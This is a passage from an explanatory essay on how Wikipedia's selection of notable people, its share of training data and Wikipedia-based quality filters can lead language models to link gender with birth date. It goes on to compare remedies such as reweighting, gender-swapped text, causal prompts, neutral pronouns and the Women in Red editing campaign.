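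In OLMo 7B, tuning raised women's share by 52 points for scientists but by only 10 for construction workers, so it can't have multiplied the odds by the same factor for both. A rise of 52 points requires the odds to grow about tenfold, which would have taken construction workers from roughly 13% women in the corpus to about 60%. Post-training can therefore widen or narrow the gaps between occupations as well as raise women's share overall, and a distorted gap in a tuned model could come from either the training text or the tuning.

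Base models with public training text are thus better for testing whether notability has an effect. For each occupation, researchers could calculate the odds that a person is a woman in the workforce, in Wikipedia's biographies, in the rest of the corpus and in the base model's output. If the biographies affect the model, it should underrepresent women most in the occupations where Wikipedia does, even after accounting for the workforce and the other text. Researchers could run this test with Dolma and OLMo 7B for many of the 220 occupations that Thaler and colleagues have already counted.

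## How far Wikipedia's selection reaches into web-scale training data

Wikipedia made up about three quarters of BERT's training text, but only 0.04% of OLMo 3's main training text. If models learn the link between gender and birth date only from Wikipedia's own articles, that link should have weakened since BERT's release in 2018. But Wikipedia can also affect training indirectly, because some developers have used it as a standard of good writing when choosing which web pages to keep.

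### Wikipedia's share and the number of passes

The size of a source does not show how much a model learns from it, because developers choose how many times to train the model on each source.

| Model | Wikipedia text available | Passes through it | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 2.5 billion words | About 40 | 76% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 billion tokens | 3.4 | 3% |
| OLMo 3, main stage (2025) | 3.7 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | About two thirds of one | 0.04% |

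Besides Wikipedia, BERT's only training data was 800 million words of books, according to *BERT*, a set of slides by Devlin, one of the model's developers.

Wikipedia made up a larger share of GPT-3's training examples than of the text collected for training. It was 0.6% of the 499 billion tokens that OpenAI had collected, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better more often, which raised Wikipedia's share of the training examples to 3%. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. On average, a sentence on Wikipedia was therefore used nearly eight times as often as a sentence on an ordinary web page that had passed OpenAI's filter.

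*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the main training stage of the OLMo 3 model used 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 2.51 billion came from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. The developers used about two thirds of the available text from these sites once, while they repeated the best-rated web pages up to seven times. In a shorter second stage of 100 billion tokens, about 3% was reading-comprehension material that another language model had written from Wikipedia passages. This was about 3 billion tokens, more than all the Wikipedia text in the main stage. The material's effect on the model's gender associations would depend on how many of the passages came from biographies.

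Wikipedia makes up a much larger share of small research corpora than of web-scale ones, because it stays about the same size however large the corpus is. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a mixture of 60 billion tokens, of which 3.6 billion, or 6%, came from Wikipedia. Biographies could have a strong effect in an experiment with such a mixture but a much weaker one in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

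In McMilin's results, GPT-3 linked gender to dates and countries about as much as BERT did, although Wikipedia's smaller share of its training data (3%, against 76% for BERT) would suggest a weaker link. Either a few per cent of Wikipedia text in the mix is enough to create the link, or the models learned much of it from other text. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

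Wikipedia's share of the sentences about people born in, say, 1801 may matter more than its share of all text, because most of a web corpus has nothing to do with those people. In the earlier invented example, women were 9.1% of the early biographies and 25% of the late ones. Suppose that women are half of the people in all other text about both cohorts. If Wikipedia supplies 1% of the sentences about each cohort, women's share of the combined text is 49.6% for the early cohort and 49.8% for the late one. If Wikipedia supplies half of the sentences, the shares are 29.5% and 37.5%. Nobody appears to have measured Wikipedia's share of such sentences in a real corpus. Histories and old newspapers would also have more men than women, so assuming an even split probably overstates women's share of the other text.

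### How GPT-3's filter chose web pages

OpenAI used Wikipedia a second time, to help train a filter for Common Crawl. The filter worked in four steps.

1. OpenAI collected examples of good text from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl served as the contrast.
2. A program reduced each document to a list of word counts, which ignores the order of the words.
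3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, learned to tell the two groups apart from these counts. It then gave every page in Common Crawl a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pages more like the good examples.
4. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare. It kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score.

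With OpenAI's settings, the chance of keeping a page with score s is 1 / (2 − s)⁹. A page that scores 1 always stays, one that scores 0.9 has a 42% chance, and one that scores 0.5 has a 2.6% chance. A page that scores 0 still has about a 1 in 500 chance, because OpenAI wanted to keep a few pages unlike the good examples.

*The Pile* (2021), which describes a public corpus, reports that a similar classifier would have kept 6% of pages with OpenAI's setting, so the developers chose a looser setting that kept 24%.

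Other developers, including Meta for its first LLaMA model, have trained filters on the pages that Wikipedia articles cite. This type of filter is the closest to the notability rule, because editors cite the independent, edited sources that the rule requires. But the filter learns what those sources look like and doesn't learn which people they cover.

### What newer corpora use instead

OLMo 3's developers defined quality without using Wikipedia. They took their examples of good text from collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, and from ELI5, a set of plain-language answers to questions. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages within each topic by quality score, so pages about fashion were compared only with each other. They then discarded low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones. The filter could still favor some narrower subjects within each topic,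 and the developers separately gave more weight to science and software.

Another method is to ask a language model to judge each page. *Data Caricatures* (2025), an audit of how 16 filters treat African American Language, includes two that work this way. Some filters still use Wikipedia, however. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic corpus whose developers used Wikipedia articles among their examples of good text.

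For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows which filter the developers used. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering vaguely or not at all.

Filtering a corpus with a classifier trained on Wikipedia does not necessarily make the corpus resemble Wikipedia. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that such classifiers improve a corpus mainly by removing bad text rather than by making the rest resemble their examples of good text. They can also learn irrelevant clues, such as when one classifier rated short texts highly because its good examples happened to be short.

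### Whose writing the filters favour

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it on 240 million tokens of text treated as high quality, split equally between Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and on the same amount of Common Crawl. It classified 91.7% of new text correctly. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools, and compared the average scores of 968 schools with official data on the schools and their surroundings.

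Larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each of the following went with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score, with the other factors held equal:

- a county population that was 14 points more urban
- 17 points more adults with a college degree
- a doubling of home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

These effects are small, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered much more. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Articles on a topic whose leading words were "people", "women" and "media" scored 20 points higher, so the filter did not simply give lower scores to writing about women. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you"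 scored about 5 points lower.

The scores had little relation to other ideas of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news sites, and prize-winning plays and poetry scored below fan fiction.

The study covers teenagers at schools that used one particular website template, and it does not give the writers' gender. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of writers in *AboutMe* by using the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. They used a language model to find the roles that people gave themselves, such as "I am a designer", and a place-name program to assign websites to countries. They then took another page from each site and ran ten filters on it. Four of the filters were classifiers trained on different examples of good text. One of these was trained on Wikipedia alone and another on the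 pages Wikipedia cites.

The classifiers were compared on which pages each would keep if it kept only the top-scoring 10%, and which it would remove if it removed only the bottom 10%. A filter that favored no role would keep about 10% of each role's pages in the first case and remove about 10% in the second.

| Good examples | Roles kept most often | Roles removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Laureate (35%), soprano (33%), conductor (32%) | Wedding planner (21%), home inspector, "momma" and dental assistant (20% each) |
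| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent (32%), mayor, historian (30% each) | Quilter (25%), home inspector, crafter (24% each) |

Several of the favoured roles often lead to a Wikipedia article, while some of the disfavoured ones are mostly held by women. Topic could explain both patterns without the notability rule, because Wikipedia has many articles about music and few about weddings or house repairs, and the classifiers strongly preferred some topics to others. Lucy and colleagues deliberately did not examine gender, because "about" pages often do not state it and guessing would cause errors. Their results therefore cannot show whether a female conductor's page is as likely to be kept as a male conductor's.

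A page's place of origin affected its scores from the quality classifiers less than its topic did. Several of the ten filters gave low scores to pages from Asia, most clearly those meant only to recognise English. One of these was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because it misclassified foreign names as foreign words. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output, but pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all the quality filters based on example texts.

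### A style filter is not a notability test

The notability rule selects people who have been written about, while a quality filter selects pages regardless of whom they describe. A well-written local history about an unknown woman born in 1801 could pass the filter even though she would not qualify for a Wikipedia article, and a badly written page about Napoleon could fail.

A filter would link gender to birth date only if it broke the product condition, meaning that the rate at which it kept pages about women, relative to pages about men, changed with birth date. It could do so without using gender. Suppose a corpus mentions 1,000 men and 1,000 women from an early cohort. History pages contain 800 of the men and 200 of the women, and family-tree pages contain the rest. The filter keeps 40% of history pages and 10% of family-tree pages, so 340 men and 160 women remain. In a late cohort of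 the same size, both genders are split evenly between the two kinds of page, so 250 men and 250 women remain. Filtering has lowered women's share of the early cohort from 50% to 32% and left their share of the late cohort at 50%.

No published study appears to have set out to test the product condition on a quality filter, but Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures allow a rough check for gender and origin. They found the names of people in samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, matched them to Wikipedia titles and took each person's details from Wikidata. They then applied two filters modelled on GPT-3's, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on OpenWebText, the public copy of WebText. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

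| People mentioned | Mentions per sample | Kept by Wikipedia filter | Kept by OpenWebText filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 85,276 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Western women | 22,185 | 87.3% | 66.9% |
| Post-colonial men | 15,272 | 82.8% | 57.4% |
| Post-colonial women | 5,292 | 88.8% | 66.6% |

Both filters kept a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. Before filtering, the odds that a mention was of a woman were 1.33 times as high for post-colonial people as for Western people. By the odds-ratio formula, the Wikipedia filter raises this ratio to 1.39 (a factor of 1.04), and the OpenWebText filter lowers it to 1.28 (a factor of 0.96). Both factors are close to 1, so both filters nearly satisfied the product condition.

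The check matched names to Wikipedia titles, so it left out people without an article. If the filters treat pages about those people differently, these figures would not show it. "Western" and "post-colonial" are very broad groups, which could also hide larger differences between countries.

Filters for offensive text also remove mentions of women and men at different rates, but the ones Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed little. Filtering with a list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, compared with 3.0% for post-colonial women and 1.6% for post-colonial men. These removals change the odds ratio between gender and origin by less than 1%.

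A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined four such filters on 72,659 sentences that at least one of them had flagged. The same list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Several filters also flagged sentences about women and about Central Americans unusually often. But the audit reports gender and region separately, so it cannot show whether the filters link the two, and none of the four filters is based on Wikipedia.

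None of these audits sorts people by birth date, the feature where a false link would be easiest to recognise. Researchers could extend Stranisci and Hardmeier's method to birth dates by taking those from Wikidata too. To include people whom the notability rule leaves out, they would also need names from a source such as a census or parish register.

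## Attempts to remove or work around the bias

To find what share of the people born in 1801 were women, an analyst needs data from outside the biographies, such as a census or birth register. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) sets out when selected data is enough by itself and when an analyst also needs outside data.

### The recovery theorem

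Let X be the information used to predict Y, and let S=1 mean that a case was selected. Selected data gives P(Y | X, S=1), but the analyst wants P(Y | X) for the whole population. By the theorem, the analyst can recover P(Y | X) from the selected data and the causal graph if and only if Y is independent of S given X, meaning that once X is known, learning that a case was selected doesn't change the probability of Y.

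If the condition holds, the two probabilities are equal and no correction is needed. Otherwise, no method can recover P(Y | X) without further data or assumptions, however many cases the analyst collects. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by constructing pairs of populations that differ in P(Y | X) but look identical after selection.

In the original birth-date example, the early cohort of 100,000 people is half women but has biographies of only 4 women and 40 men. Another cohort of 100,000 would have the same numbers of biographies if only 9.1% of its people were women and Wikipedia included everyone at the same rate, 44 per 100,000. The biographies alone cannot distinguish the two cohorts. A human reader dismisses the second only because of what they know about births from other sources.

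A sentence that leaves gender open fails the condition for the following reasons.

1. The text X, such as "In 1801, ___ was a child", gives the date but no clue to gender.
2. The missing pronoun Y depends on the child's gender.
3. Inclusion in Wikipedia, S, also depends on gender, through access to resources.
4. Someone who has read the sentence and then learns that the child later got a biography should therefore lower the probability of "she", from 50% to 9.1% in the invented example.

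By contrast, the missing word in "In 1801, the girl lost ___ hat" is "her" whether or not the girl ever got a biography. Selection adds no information, so the condition holds.

The condition is either met or not met, and it does not measure the size of the error. McMilin's toy model does not meet it even when the task is well specified, because the text never completely determines the pronoun. Yet selection hardly changes the predictions in that case.

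### What outside data adds

Bareinboim and colleagues also show how to combine selected data with population data. The analyst needs a further variable, C, that both datasets record and that accounts for whatever dependence remains between Y and S. Then

P(Y | X) = the sum, over all values c, of P(Y | X, C=c, S=1) × P(C=c | X)

The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from the population.

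The formula recovers the correct share of women in the earlier example with two countries, where C is the country. Women were 10% of engineers in country A and 30% in country B, but Wikipedia included people from A at nine times the rate of people from B, so women were 12% of the engineers with biographies instead of 20%. Biographies give the right share of women within each country, and labour statistics, which don't need to record gender, show that half of the engineers work in each. The formula gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

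Birth date offers no such shortcut, because inclusion depends on gender within every cohort. C could be access to resources, which McMilin suggested in 2022 could be estimated from census and labour statistics. But the formula also needs data on access for the people in Wikipedia, and nobody has recorded it. The other candidate for C is gender itself. Biographies would then provide the pronouns writers use for women and for men, and the census would provide each group's share of the cohort, which is about half. The resulting answer of 50% is correct but comes entirely from the census.

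### Weighting the biographies

An analyst who knows the inclusion rates can weight each biography by the inverse of its group's rate. A woman in the early group had an 8 in 100,000 chance of getting a biography, so each of the four who got one represents 12,500 women.

| Group | Biographies | Inclusion rate per 100,000 | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early men | 40 | 80 | 1,250 | 50,000 |
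| Early women | 4 | 8 | 12,500 | 50,000 |
| Late men | 60 | 120 | 833 | 50,000 |
| Late women | 20 | 40 | 2,500 | 50,000 |

After weighting, women make up half of both cohorts and the odds ratio is 1. In training, a developer could apply the weights by multiplying the loss on each biography by its weight, or by showing the model some biographies more often. Only the ratio of women's to men's weights within each cohort matters for the pronoun. A woman's biography would have to count ten times as much as a man's in the early cohort, and three times as much in the late cohort.

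Weighting makes a few people represent many. If one of the four early women was a queen, the weighted data contain 12,500 queens. The model would learn the right share of women in the early cohort but greatly overestimate how many of them were queens. Weighting also makes estimates less stable. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 1 for early men and 10 for early women, it is 80² / 440, or about 14.5, so the 44 early biographies give estimates about as stable as those from 14 or 15 equally weighted ones.

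Weighting also assumes that women with Wikipedia biographies resemble women without them. Klein and Konieczny's suggestion that many early women were notable through their families makes this doubtful. Weighting cannot help where a group included no women, as with the early House of Commons, because there are no women's biographies to weight.

Weighting the biographies does not repair a model that has already been trained. The weights change how much each biography counts during training, and a trained model no longer holds the biographies as separate items. Its developers would have to retrain it, or at least train it further on weighted text.

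Developers could try to correct a model's predictions, for example by multiplying the odds of "she" by ten whenever a sentence mentions 1801. If the model had learned its probabilities only from the invented biographies, this would restore an even split in "In 1801, ___ was a child". A real model also learned from other text, so the right factor is unknown. The correction would also make some other predictions worse. For example, it would raise the probability of "she" from 1% to 9% in a sentence about somebody's father in 1801.

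McMilin considered reweighting learned predictions but called it "unsatisfying". In a gender-neutral sentence, only a weight of zero removes the link, which amounts to ignoring what the model learned. This is reasonable but requires knowing which sentences are gender-neutral.

### Swapping genders in the training text

Joshi, Pan and He found in 2022 that balancing the training data works against bias from features that are irrelevant to the correct answer. McMilin replied in a 2024 paper that the links created by selection involve similarly irrelevant features but "cannot be debiased via data balancing".

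The paper reports no experiment with balanced data. It supports the claim with the recovery theorem, which rules out a correction only if the analyst adds no outside information. Balancing does add outside information, because the analyst has to decide what the right balance is. For birth date, the analyst knows that women should be about half of every cohort, so the theorem gives no reason to think that balancing by date must fail.

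An experiment from January 2026 seems at first to refute McMilin. In the text that Trhlik and colleagues used to train their small BERT-like models, words for men and boys were twice as common as words for women and girls (2.07% of the text against 1.03%). Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word balanced the two exactly and made the text about 59% longer. Measured bias grew during training on the original text but not on the balanced text. Models trained on the balanced text learned some aspects of language more slowly but nearly caught up with longer training. Four runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

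The two works are about different biases, however. McMilin's claim concerns links between gender and dates. The BabyLM experiment did not test for these, because Trhlik and colleagues averaged the scores from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, neither of which covers them. A model could improve on both benchmarks and still make "she" more probable when the date is 2001 than when it is 1801.

Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences should weaken the link between gender and birth date. In the invented example, 40 early men and 4 early women would become 44 of each, and 60 late men and 20 late women would become 80 of each, so the odds ratio would fall from 3.33 to 1. The masked gender task would show whether a model trained on this data also loses the link. It might not lose it completely, because the swaps leave other clues in place. For example, a name such as "William" stays in the copied sentence,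 so early dates would still appear more often near men's names.

Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences to the training data creates many false statements about real people. The Wikipedia article on Donna Strickland can truthfully call her the third woman to win the Nobel Prize in Physics, but the swapped copy calls her the third man. Because the true and false versions each appear once, minimising the loss on the pair does not teach a model to favour the true one. The swap also falsifies historical statements. For example, a sentence saying that women could not sit in the House of Commons before 1918 is copied as one saying that men could not.

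A developer could leave named people out of the gender swaps to avoid adding false facts. But nearly every sentence in a biography is about a named person, so the biographies would keep their link between gender and date. Weighting adds nothing false, but it repeats the same few early women and so provides less variety than swapping, which creates many fictional ones.

Swapping also suits birth date much better than occupation. Among the invented engineers with biographies, 150 were women and 850 were men, which matched the workforce. Swapping would produce 1,000 of each, and a model trained on the result would estimate women's share of engineers at 50% instead of 15%. This helps a developer who wants stories with as many female engineers as male ones, but it introduces an error if the developer wants the model to estimate the actual workforce.

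Trhlik and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the text, changing references to gender and race at random. This reduced measured bias more than the systematic swaps did and slightly improved the trained models' language skills. It would still put false statements about named people into the text unless the rewriting model left references to those people unchanged.

### Prompts based on a causal graph

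People who use a commercial model can change the prompt but not the training text. In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed prompts from a causal graph that includes selection. In their graph, the training text is a subset of an imaginary, ideally diverse collection. Gender does not cause occupation in this graph, and the two have no common cause. They are linked in the training text because texts that pair a chief executive with "he" or a secretary with "she" were more likely to be included.

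Li and colleagues use selection much as McMilin does, but with a different target population. McMilin compares the model with real people, among whom gender and birth date are unrelated. Li and colleagues compare it with a world free of stereotypes, so they aim to remove even links that exist in the workforce.

Li and colleagues regard a prompt as another selection step, which favours some of the associations a model has learned over others. They propose three kinds of instruction and illustrate them with a sentence in which a driver offers a teacher a ride "but she had an accident on the way". The task is to identify whom "she" refers to.

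- *Point to a fact that does not involve gender.* The user first replaces the pronoun with each occupation in turn and asks which version is more likely in real life. It is more likely that the driver had the accident, and the user includes this answer when asking the original question.
- *Counteract the existing link.* The prompt asks the model to assume that men and women are equally represented among drivers and among teachers.
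- *Rule out the use of gender.* The prompt tells the model not to use gender information in its answer.

Li and colleagues prove that the model's decision will be independent of gender if all three instructions have their full intended effect, but they acknowledge that it may be hard to get a model to comply fully.

They tested the first two instructions together on WinoBias, a 2018 set of sentences similar to Winogender. Each sentence has a version that fits the stereotype and a version that goes against it, and bias is measured by the gap in accuracy between them. These are the results for the harder sentences, which require some world knowledge.

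| Model | Fits stereotype, plain question | Against stereotype, plain question | Fits stereotype, combined prompt | Against stereotype, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 79.2% | 43.0% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.0% | 63.0% | 84.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude 2 | 92.1% | 67.6% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4 | 98.0% | 82.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% |

The gap in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it shrank for every model, but not always for the same reason. GPT-4 became much more accurate on the sentences that go against the stereotype and barely less accurate on the others. Claude 2's gap fell from 25 points to 1 mostly because its accuracy on the stereotyped sentences dropped by 17 points, and it gave fewer correct answers overall.

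Li and colleagues also tried the two instructions separately. Their breakdown of right and wrong answers gives the following gaps, in percentage points.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 43.3 | 18.9 |
| Assume equal representation | 28.8 | 18.3 |
| Point to the fact | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| Both | 11.9 | 2.2 |

For GPT-4, nearly all of the improvement came from pointing to the fact. Telling it to assume equal numbers of men and women had almost no effect by itself.

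That is discouraging for sentences about dates. The model can work out the correct answer to the driver sentence without considering gender, but "In 1801, ___ was a child" has no correct answer. A prompt can therefore only tell the model to assume that men and women are equally common in every year, and instructions of that kind barely affected GPT-4. This assumption is at least true, unlike the same assumption about drivers and teachers. Li and colleagues did not test dates, and their newest models are from 2023, so current models may respond better.

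### Leaving an open question open

A model can also avoid guessing a person's gender when the text doesn't give it, by writing "they" or asking the user. McMilin mentions two simple policies, always using gender-neutral pronouns and choosing a gender at random, and explains why neither works everywhere. Both are acceptable when a doctor tells a man that the doctor will be on vacation, but not when the doctor tells the man that he would be at risk without a vaccination, because the text has already given the man's gender. "They" would also make it unclear whether the doctor, the man or both were at risk.

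The policy therefore has to apply only to sentences that leave gender unspecified, and McMilin proposed the date-based detection score for finding them. On the extended Winogender sentences, McMilin reports that the score for GPT-3.5 SFT detected 74% of the underspecified sentences and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged. A program that changed the pronoun to "they" whenever the score flagged a sentence would do so correctly in about 266 of the 360 underspecified sentences and leave the model's guess in place in the other 94. It would wrongly remove a known gender from about 6 of the remaining 120 sentences. The GPT-3.5 SFT result was one of the two best, but for Flan-UL2 the score missed 54% of the underspecified sentences.

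A developer could also ask the model whether the text states the person's gender. This would not require access to word probabilities or depend on the model associating gender with dates.

"They" is not always an option, because translating from a language without gendered pronouns into one with gendered nouns or adjectives often requires choosing a gender. McMilin lists such translation among the tasks where the problem arises. A translator's tool could ask the user or offer both versions, but a program that translates documents in bulk with no user present would need a rule for such cases.

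Choosing a gender at random, with equal probability, gives the right proportions for birth date over many sentences, although it will get the gender of half of the individuals wrong. For occupation, it gives the wrong proportions, as gender-swapped training text does, because it describes half of all engineers as women.

All of these policies leave the learned link in the model. If a user asks for a story set in 1801, the model might write "they" throughout and still name the main character William.

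### Adding women to Wikipedia

Changing Wikipedia would deal with the problem closer to its source. The largest organised effort to do this is Women in Red, which Roger Bamkin and Rosie Stephenson-Goodknight founded in July 2015. It is named after the red links that mark articles nobody has written yet, and its members maintain hundreds of lists of women who may qualify for an article.

Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red counts 255,624 new articles between its founding and the end of 2025. A bot compiles the lists behind this total from new biographies of people whom Wikidata records as female, so the total includes articles by editors with no connection to the project. The yearly number fell from 30,119 in 2020 to 18,854 in 2025.

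Women's share of new biographies is a better measure of what has changed. From the start of 2018 to the end of 2025, the English Wikipedia gained 597,741 biographies, of which 164,905 (27.6%) were about women. If that share had stayed at 17.4%, women's share of existing biographies in 2018, Wikipedia would have added about 104,000 biographies of women, roughly 61,000 fewer than it did.

It is uncertain how much of this rise is due to Women in Red. *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing* (Odell, Lemus-Rojas and Brys) credits the rise since 2014 largely to Women in Red and similar projects. Koren counts at least 15 groups that work on Wikipedia's gender gaps. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, as more women entered the professions that lead to press coverage.

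Organised editing also affects how much Wikipedia says about each woman, which matters because a language model learns from the words in articles rather than the number of articles. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* describes a study by Langrock and González-Bailón, who compared the results of feminist edit-a-thons with 8,000 other biographies. The events produced new articles about women and increased views. Bayer and Czarking0 report that, among American biology professors, women's biographies tend to be longer than those of men with the same h-index. If a woman's article is twice as long as a man's, it may give a model about twice as many pronouns to learn from.

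Adding only recent women strengthens the link between gender and birth date, as the earlier campaign example showed. The table compares different ways of adding ten women to the same invented biographies, with 40 early men and 60 late ones.

| Ten new biographies | Early women | Late women | Women's share overall | Odds ratio, late to early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 4 | 20 | 19.4% | 3.33 |
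| All from the late cohort | 4 | 30 | 25.4% | 5.00 |
| Two early, eight late | 6 | 28 | 25.4% | 3.11 |
| All from the early cohort | 14 | 20 | 25.4% | 0.95 |

Every version of the campaign raises women's overall share by 6 percentage points. If all ten women are from the late cohort, the link between gender and birth date strengthens, and the odds ratio rises from 3.33 to 5. If all ten are from the early cohort, the link almost disappears. There is currently one early woman for every five late ones, so a campaign weakens the link if more than one in six of the women it adds is from the early cohort.

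The shortage of sources that The Signpost describes makes it harder to add articles about early women, but editors still add some. Of 20 Women in Red articles that appeared in Wikipedia's "Did you know" feature in May and June 2026, four were about women born before 1800: a daughter of Genghis Khan, an Anglo-Saxon visionary and two women from revolutionary France. Editors choose these items for their interest, so the proportion among all new articles could be quite different. Sorting the new articles by the birth dates on Wikidata would show whether the real campaign is strengthening or weakening the link between gender and birth date.
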